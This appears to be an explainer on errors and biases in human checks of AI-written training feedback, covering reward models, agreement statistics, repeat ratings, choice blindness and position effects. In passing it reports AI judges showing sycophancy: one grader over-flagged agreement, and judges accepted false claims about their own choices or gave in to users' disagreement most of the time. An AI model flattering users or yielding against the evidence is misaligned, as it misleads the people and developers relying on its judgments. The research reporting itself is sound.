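# Rater error and bias in human review of AI training feedback

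## What do people still check when AI models produce the training feedback?

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a second phase, called post-training, it learns which of its possible answers to give, using feedback on the answers it produces. People once wrote most of this feedback. Other AI models now write much of it, as labels, scores, critiques and lists of criteria, which are usually called AI feedback. People still check some of it. A human check is any point at which a person reviews, corrects, samples or makes the final decision on AI feedback. Psychologists and statisticians have studied for decades the kinds of errors people make in these checks. Reviewers contradict one another, get tired, and lean toward an answer that is already on the screen. How much harm an error does depends on where in the training process it occurs.

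### From a preference label to a trained model

A preference label records a person's decision about which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. A rater makes this decision from scratch, while a reviewer judges feedback that already exists. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other.

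Labels cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model might give, so the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The symbols r_A and r_B stand for the rewards of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. If the reward model gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a rater prefers A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, which is 0.31 for a label in favour of A and 1.31 for a label in favour of B. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower the total loss, so a label for A widens the gap between the rewards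 and a label for B narrows it. The unexpected label for B has about 2.7 times as strong an effect on the gap, which is one reason why a wrong label on an easy pair matters.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts, and nobody checks the scores one by one. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference labels, which matter just as much in that case.

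### What AI models took over

Human labels are slow and expensive. Lambert describes a fairly small contract in which a data vendor charges around $500,000 and delivers weekly over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches.

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater, for a fraction of the price. Its instructions are ordinary text. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Microsoft in which the judge's prompt contains a description of the task, a few worked examples and the customer's written principles about what makes one answer better than another. A general-purpose model then uses that prompt to label the entire dataset.

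Rubrics, which came next, are lists of weighted criteria for particular prompts. Earlier methods built them from expert-written reference answers or large amounts of human annotation, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), while newer ones generate them directly from the prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to write the criteria and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to mark every answer against them as yes, partly or no, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 receive a yes, a partly and a no, the rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. The reward combines this score with an overall mark from the same judge and some automatic checks of things like length. They trained four models this way on 13,000 prompts, without any human preference labels or reference answers, and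 all four improved on average across five benchmarks.

Models have also taken over some of the checking. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one model annotated 2,400 answers and three others annotated them again. After the second round, 91.7% of the resulting preference pairs kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its AI judge on the median marks of several frontier models. Pooling models this way removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that an AI rater may share failure modes with the AI judges it is supposed to check, so people still need to check for shared mistakes.

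### The human checks that remain

There is no public count of how many AI labels people check for the best-known commercial models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The documented cases come from companies and research groups that chose to publish, so they may not be typical.

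The fullest account is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all with AI-written prompts or answers, and trained on 26 million of them. People worked only in the first of two stages. For each pair, AI models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for deciding. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then approved or corrected these notes and picked the better answer, taking between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. For many objective questions, annotators also saw whether a model had marked each answer correct or incorrect, but they still read the answer "in general".

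This is dependent verification, in which the reviewer sees the machine's verdict while checking it. In independent verification, the reviewer labels the item again without seeing that verdict. Liu and colleagues classify all of their first-stage checking as human annotation because the annotators remained responsible for the final choice, but those annotators saw more than the two answers they were comparing.

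The number of human-verified pairs is also uncertain. The paper reports a total of fewer than 500,000, but the team's stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months comes to about 100,000.

Auditing a random sample takes less work. The Skywork team drew 500 items and had people grade the models' notes. The reviewers, who could see the labels they were grading, accepted the task category in 96.2% of cases, the level of controversy in 90.6% and the objectivity label in 87.4%. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had people judge independently instead. They had trained a reward model for grammar correction on 2,400 pairs, keeping only pairs on which three AI judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) all agreed. Four people then judged 50 of these unanimous pairs and 50 that the filter had rejected. At least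 three of the four people agreed on 31 of the unanimous pairs, and the AI label matched their choice on 24 of those, or 77.4%. The two audits measured different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that independent reviewers are stricter. The second audit was also too small to give a precise rate, since 24 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 89%.

Random samples spend most of their effort on labels that are fine. Xu and colleagues therefore send people the cases in which the AI label looks doubtful. Their method goes through these steps:

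1. A model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it has just learned from. Easy, consistent pairs rise to the top, while pairs that conflict with the general pattern sink.
3. The method reverses the labels at the very bottom automatically, on the ground that they are almost certainly wrong.
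4. People label the pairs just above these, the corrected data train a new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

On two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, the method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human labels. People also check a small part of the top of the ranking, under 0.1% of the data, to make sure the model has understood the task. The method is weak against mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently, because these become part of the general pattern and rise to the top of the ranking, where people check only that small part.

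Sometimes a single person settles disputes. In the evaluation of AI judges reported in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, one member of the research team decided 183 items, including some on which two judges had disagreed. This person knew the purpose of the study but did not see the labels of individual items. On two tasks, the decisions favoured one of the judges, GPT-6, by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy more than the benchmark's own labels had. The team used the items for evaluation, not training, but the results show how much one adjudicator can change a comparison.

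Of the checks people still do, supplying gold labels has the widest effect, because developers treat these labels as correct when they score everything else. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each spent six hours judging the same 500 sentences, with the same instructions as the models. They agreed on 414 and discussed the rest. Their verdicts determined which model was rated the best judge for a dataset with 22,947 sentences in its training portion alone.

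At GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, built a similar check for testing public bodies' chatbots, again for evaluation rather than training. The reviewer sees an AI verdict with the relevant passages highlighted, and must pick a label from a list instead of clicking "approve". This is meant to discourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. An AI judge counts toward the final score only if it agrees well enough with the human labels. The threshold is low, a macro F1 above 0.5. Macro F1 averages an accuracy score across the possible labels, and random guessing between two equally common labels would score about 0.5. In a three-week pilot across four applications, people reviewed about 40 outputs. If seeing the AI verdict swayed them, comparing the AI judges with their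 labels would also make the judges look more accurate than they are.

People can also write the criteria. The customers in Xu's system write the principles, and the testers in Singapore write or choose the rubrics, although a model then rewrites custom ones into a more structured form. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, against AI-written rubrics and used expert-written rubrics only for the held-out test, which covered medical conversations. The same AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applied both sets, and no person marked the medical answers.

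### Noise, bias and honest disagreement

Errors at any of these points can be noise or bias, which call for different remedies. Noise varies without direction, like a slip of attention, while bias runs in the same direction across items or raters. If three raters each get one label in five wrong, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong in only 10.4% of cases. But if all three favour the longer answer whatever its content, the vote reproduces that preference and makes it look like a consensus. Lambert lists length among the known biases in preference data, together with formatting, the first few words of an answer, and sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of truth). Sycophancy is hard to remove because the raters themselves like it, and labelling guides seldom mention it.

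AI judges have their own biases, which comparison with human labels can reveal. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators labelled 299 items for inappropriate agreement with the user, without seeing the AI grader's labels. Their majority found it in 131. The AI grader found it somewhat more often, and its disagreements with the majority were mostly in that direction. Random errors alone would not be expected to produce this imbalance when the items are split almost evenly. The annotators were more consistent, with all three agreeing on 269 of the 297 items that had three clear verdicts, but they had discussed their conflicts first, which raises agreement.

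Some disagreement between raters is not error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the usual mathematical assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a population. If 70% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, about thirty out of a hundred raters will choose the gentle answer without making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this split as a reward gap of 0.85 between the two answers, but a gold label names one answer as correct and wrongly counts the thirty as errors. If one of the answers contains a wrong sum, however, choosing it can be a mistake.

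Published pipelines mostly avoid this problem. In the Skywork data, models classed 74.8% of pairs as objective, and the annotators prioritized objective pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They also followed the guideline for each pair rather than their own taste, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may lose minority preferences. In the grammar audit by Ryu and colleagues, the 77.4% figure excludes the 19 unanimous pairs without a human consensus. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that a reported accuracy usually describes the questions on which people agree.

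### Counting a reviewer's errors

Where a correct answer does exist, two numbers describe a reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of right labels that the reviewer leaves alone. Take an invented batch of 1,000 AI labels of which 100 are wrong, a prevalence of 10%, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%:

| | AI label is wrong | AI label is right |
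|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 70 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer leaves it | 30 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If every flag reverses a preference label, the batch ends up with 75 wrong labels, made up of 30 errors the reviewer missed and 45 the reviewer introduced. The error rate falls only from 10% to 7.5%, even though the reviewer catches most mistakes and rarely flags a good label.

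Asking the reviewer to be more vigilant may not help. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the theory to AI models that refuse unsafe requests, and its measure of discriminability also works for reviewers without change: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of 2.17. If told to flag anything doubtful, the same person might reach a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%, and d′ would still be 2.17. Misses would fall to 16, but false alarms would rise to 108, leaving 124 wrong labels in the batch, more than before the review.

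### Why one error can travel far

A wrong gold label in the Skywork pipeline can affect many training pairs, whereas a wrong label in ordinary labelling spoils one training example. Gold labels help determine which version of the reward model is best. They also serve as worked examples, at most eight per prompt, for AI judges deciding similar pairs. And they train a separate "gold" reward model that helps determine which of the remaining millions of pairs stay in the data. There are about 100,000 human-verified pairs and 26 million training pairs, or roughly 260 training pairs for each human-verified one.

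A single careless label probably does limited damage in such a system, since the other examples in the prompt and the votes of several models would tend to outweigh it. A bias shared by the annotators is more dangerous because the pipeline retrieves examples by similarity. If the annotators misjudged one kind of question in the same way, the judge's prompt would include several of their mistakes whenever that kind of question came up.

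Liu and colleagues give some evidence of how much the human contribution matters. In a one-round trial, filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The judges in the early rounds were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the 0.1-point gain is a poor guide to what an AI judge could do in late 2026.

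Rubrics spread errors in a similar way. Weng's system writes each rubric once and applies it to every answer the policy produces for that prompt, so a reviewer who let a bad criterion through would approve it for all of those answers. A mistake in approving an AI judge can affect even more answers. If a lenient calibration leads a reviewer to approve a judge that wrongly rewards one answer in a hundred, the judge will give 100,000 wrong rewards across ten million answers, and the reviewer will see none of them.

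The judge's own scores will not reveal the problem either. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, a tool in which a language model grades the relevance of documents, to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition. The reordering improved the results according to human grades, so the judge was useful. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, twelve systems came out above 0.95 on a common measure of ranking quality whose maximum is 1, while human grades put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust the AI labels and stop judging for themselves. Independent human grades exposed the gap in this case, but rubber-stamped ones would not have.

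## How often do raters disagree with each other and with themselves?

AI judges are usually evaluated against human grades, so the consistency of those grades matters. In several well-known studies, two people comparing the same pair of AI answers picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, and some from people wanting different things from an assistant. Telling these apart requires better statistics than a percentage and, usually, asking the same person again.

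### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 AI answers for harmful content:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer A passes | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

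They agree on 90 answers. But if each had flagged six answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 89, because 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The two reviewers have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. If each had flagged half of the answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. The low kappa reflects a disagreement an auditor would care about, since reviewer B confirms only one in six of reviewer A's flags.

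A milder case appears in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where two AI models sorted the same set of replies. They agreed on 95.8% of them with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) advise researchers to report a chance-corrected statistic instead of a percentage. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when several raters see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different raters see different items. On all three, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

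Kappa depends on how common errors are, even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. Two reviewers who each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and who err independently, agree on 82% of labels whether errors are common or rare. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the labels are wrong, but 0.25 if only 5% are. A low kappa on a batch with few errors therefore does not prove that the reviewers were careless, and kappas from batches with different mixes of labels are hard to compare. The full table of counts is more informative than either percent agreement or kappa.

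### Agreement on preference data

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022, according to Wu's account of the original paper. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found almost the same rate on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that year. A fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one side called it a tie.

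Agreement is no higher in newer studies. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabeled 720 HH-RLHF pairs, with two raters per pair. The two raters chose the same option (either answer or no preference) 59% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40. In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants matched the labels recorded in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time.

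Agreement also differs from accuracy. If every pair had a right answer and two equally accurate raters erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). Wu infers from the 63% that only 10 to 15% of the labels are noise. That looks too low under these assumptions, since raters with those error rates would agree on roughly 75 to 82% of pairs.

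Only some of these disagreements were outright contradictions. In the relabelled data, the two raters chose opposite answers for only 19% of pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one of them had no preference. The instructions also affected agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined so that raters would apply their own ideas of it. The two Luxembourgish speakers mentioned earlier, who had a more factual question and detailed instructions, agreed on 83% of their sentences.

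Developers can raise agreement by discarding disputed items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the items with the widest disagreement, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. This was bound to happen, because the filter removed the disagreement that kappa measures. The researchers present the smaller dataset as high in quality, but the rise in kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are right.

### The same person, asked twice

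In the earlier example, 70% of people preferred a blunt answer to a gentle one. If everyone holds a firm view, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and each person gives the same answer when asked again. If instead nobody has a firm view and each person picks the blunt answer with 70% probability each time, two people still agree 58% of the time, but each person also matches their own earlier answer only 58% of the time. Inter-rater agreement is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same raters again.

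How consistent people are with themselves depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) measured how consistently an expert corrected the grammatical labels in medieval Latin documents. This was possible because the documents are formulaic, so the same phrases returned weeks or months later, when the expert had no record of the earlier decisions. The expert gave words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always linked them to the same governing word. The paper treats these rates as an upper limit, since stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

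A rater can be consistent on one part of a task and less consistent on the part that requires interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story. Months later, the reader cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. The reader found much the same functions both times but started them one step apart, so the changes were not random. The study had only one reader and three texts, so it can't provide a general rate of how often raters disagree with themselves.

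Models label more consistently than people do. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labeled 1,000 texts twice, and the two rounds had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99. A model that makes the same mistake every time would also score that well. High self-agreement shows that a rater's labels contain little random error, but it doesn't rule out bias in either people or models.

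Survey researchers have known for decades that some answers have no stable opinion behind them. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters may also give them when a labelling form requires a score.

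### Similar prompts, different scores

Preference datasets typically lack planned repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where a rater had scored nearly the same thing twice. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, and the scores they gave the replies. *PluriHarms* (2026) introduced the other dataset, in which raters in the United States scored how harmful prompts were. Both use a scale of about 100 points.

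Ghafouri and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. They set the cut-off for treating two texts as similar at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, a threshold chosen because it exceeds roughly one standard deviation of a rater's usual shifts.

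In PRISM, 136 similar pairs (19.9%) crossed the threshold, with an average gap of 34 points. They came from 103 raters, 26.6% of those examined. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%) crossed it, and 91 of the 100 raters had at least one such gap. A share that high is expected because each rater had almost seven comparisons, and a 36% chance on each would give about 95% of raters at least one gap.

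These gaps are errors only if the paired items deserved equal scores, and many probably did not. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, which may well have differed in quality. The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate of 56.4% per PRISM rater. That figure appears to come from about 44,000 pairs with matching prompts but not necessarily matching answers, so it is a poor measure of how often raters contradict themselves.

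The strictest PRISM test kept 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching at 89 and at 15. Earlier parts of the conversation could have influenced some of these scores, but gaps this large are hard to explain as taste. The cases don't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the paper doesn't count the identical exchanges that received steady scores.

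Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 inconsistencies as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments that people form on the spot from whatever seems important. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, which partly explains why they found that every inconsistency on a greeting was a non-attitude.

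The PluriHarms comparisons came from seven pairs of prompts. Four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as a mild and a more graphic request for a story about cruelty to a cat. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 flagged gaps were in the direction the researchers expected, which means the raters had noticed a real difference in those cases.

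The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. The reactor requests may not be equivalent, however. Raters on average scored the version that mentioned ignoring alarms 15 points higher, and this shared tendency suggests that they saw a difference in content. The 16.7% is a rough estimate because one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and it covers only three pairs.

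Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing inconsistent raters changes harm labels, using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the rest. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, according to the main text. The appendix lists 17 changed prompts, without an explanation of how that makes 18.6%. It also lists 11 changes when only the less consistent raters remained, so some of the change comes from drawing on half of the pool.

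This measure can also make careful readers look inconsistent. A rater who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 20 would look perfectly consistent, while one who distinguished a request for safety advice from a request for methods would look less consistent. The filter might remove raters who draw finer distinctions, or those who are more permissive, and make the labels stricter either way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other recorded traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it when hiring.

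### Scores against choices

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people may choose one option over another, then give the rejected one a higher number when asked to put a number on each. Bansal and colleagues looked for the same effect in feedback on AI answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, converted the scores into preferences, and compared these with direct choices between the same answers.

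Scoring answers and choosing between them gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 human comparisons. Only 14.2% were true reversals, in which the scores favoured one answer and the choice favoured the other. The rest involved a tie in one format, such as when both answers scored 6. Agreement was still poor after correcting for chance, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11 calculated from the published counts. The answers in the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, so raters may have decided between them on whichever feature the format brought to mind. In one case, raters choosing between two answers preferred the denser one, which had received a low score because of its density.

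Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a cleaner test by having the same people score and compare the same items at different times. A rater's scores and choices matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time. Two different raters using the same format agreed about as often (59%), although weighted kappa was somewhat higher for one rater across formats (0.50) than for two raters within a format (0.40).

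Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than scores, but the evidence is mixed. Dsouza and Kovatchev found nearly equal agreement between raters, with a kappa of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from scores. For judgments of visual appeal, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a modest advantage for comparisons. Individual raters' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Raters also used the five-point scale differently, with one choosing its ends for 10% of the items and another for 81%.

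The feedback format can change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on scores, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select answers. When people judged the selected answers by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. An audit that uses the same format as the training labels may therefore overrate the model it checks.

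### Failing to notice a changed choice

Wu tested whether people notice when someone swaps their decision for its opposite. The method comes from a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then showed them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they happened. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

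For the AI version, Wu recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of short HH-RLHF answers to compare. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

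The written reasons are more revealing than the headline figure:

| What the written reason matched | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% |
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

In the 42 cases, people defended the answer they had turned down. One praised "a clear list of steps" that only the rejected answer contained. A larger group gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, so they may have been writing from memory and hardly reading the page. The study counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it in the written reason. But about 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who hadn't objected to any described them in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models sorted the reasons into these groups, with a manual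 check.

Fifty crowd workers are a small sample, and professional annotators might do better. The interface also made the swap hard to catch because the page showed only one answer, while professional labelling tools often show both. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that people missed, 86.2% to 94.2%, appears to treat all 200 trials as independent although each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Most importantly, 91% is not the error rate of preference labels, because in ordinary work the first click goes into the dataset and nobody reverses it. The experiment is more relevant to later checks, where a reviewer who looks at a record of an earlier decision may confirm it even if a software fault has flipped it. A fluent explanation written afterwards is also weak evidence that the label was sound.

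Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by calmly telling each that it had chosen the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply gave a choice without reasoning. When the user reported the choice correctly but openly disagreed with it, the typical judge gave in 91.4% of the time.

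### Error or information?

The standard practice is to treat disagreement as error and remove it by majority vote, by discussion or by dropping the item. The best support for this comes from raters who change their minds on a second look. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. They then checked their own labels and those of their peers. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters withdrew their own labels that they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after the peer check. Removing labels tends to raise agreement anyway, but the first step is strong evidence of error because it involved nobody else's opinion. The second step is harder to interpret because peers can reject an unusual reading as easily as a mistake.

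The opposing view is that disagreement carries information that averaging destroys. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred one response or how strongly, and that a single reward model then erases conflicting preferences. In *PluriHarms*, predictions fitted to individual raters were more accurate than predictions from the consensus. This is evidence that some of the variation is real, because knowing who the rater was would not improve predictions if the differences were pure noise.

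*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences among PRISM participants in the features they rewarded. But each person gave so few ratings that the estimates for any individual reproduced poorly, so a developer could not reliably tell from them what a particular rater wants. Personal information improved the prediction of rankings only slightly on average.

Kraus and Kroll argue that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement is a mistake. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the spread of answers is part of the result. Image labelling lies in between, because clear guidelines settle most cases but some pictures are ambiguous. Forcing agreement on a subjective task can produce labels that are consistent but useless. Kraus and Kroll retell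 the story of a study of television violence whose strict coding rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Sorting disagreements by task is a sensible start, but it can't show whether a particular disagreement is a mistake, because a rater can click carelessly on a political question and a factual question can be ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the items raters disagreed on most when scoring were mostly different from the ones they disagreed on most when choosing. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But with two raters per item, each measure of disagreement is noisy, so some mismatch would appear even if difficulty depended only on the item.

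Repeating questions is the most direct way to distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who disagree with themselves. If two raters keep giving opposite answers, they probably differ in taste or in how they understand the question. If each rater's own answers vary, there is little stable opinion for a vote to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This adds little work, but it can identify only the least steady raters. Someone who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency between about 58% and 92%.

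Raters who are consistent with themselves can also disagree with each other because they interpret the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same labels when rating the same items again, but their labels will conflict. A majority vote would then record which interpretation was more common. The remedy is to ask raters what they meant and rewrite the instructions.

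## Do presentation order and hours of work change the ratings?

Raters who contradict themselves may be reacting to how or when they saw an item rather than to the item itself. An answer may get a higher rating because of its position on the screen, an item's score may depend on the item just before it, and a rater's attention or standards may drift over a session. Researchers separate these effects by varying one factor at random. Swapping the two answers in a pair isolates the effect of position. Giving each rater a different random sequence lets researchers compare an item's scores when it follows different items. If the order is random, the average score should also stay level over a session unless the raters themselves change.

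Position and sequence effects are well documented. The evidence on fatigue is weaker, partly because raters often get better as they go.

### Showing the same pair in both orders

The simplest test for position is to show a rater the same pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped, and count the reversals. Someone who judges the content chooses the same answer both times, while someone who always takes the first answer ends up choosing a different one each time. But guessing also produces reversals, so the total is not enough. Take two invented raters who each see 100 pairs in both orders:

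| | Same answer both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who guesses | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rater who leans toward the first answer | 70 | 25 | 5 |

The guesser reverses more often than the other rater but has no position bias. Position bias is the gap between the last two columns, which is 0 for the guesser and 20 for the other rater. This gap always equals the difference between how often a rater chose the first answer and how often they chose the second. The other rater, for example, chose the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. Small tests can mislead, because if 40 of 100 pairs reverse, chance alone typically produces a gap of about six.

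In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), annotators compared 750 pairs of AI answers in both orders. They chose the same position twice in 20% of pairs, counting only the position they favoured more. Random choice would give about 25%. The 20% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they chose the other position twice. If they did so in nearly 20% of pairs, they were inconsistent but unbiased, whereas if they did so in only 5%, they strongly favoured one position.

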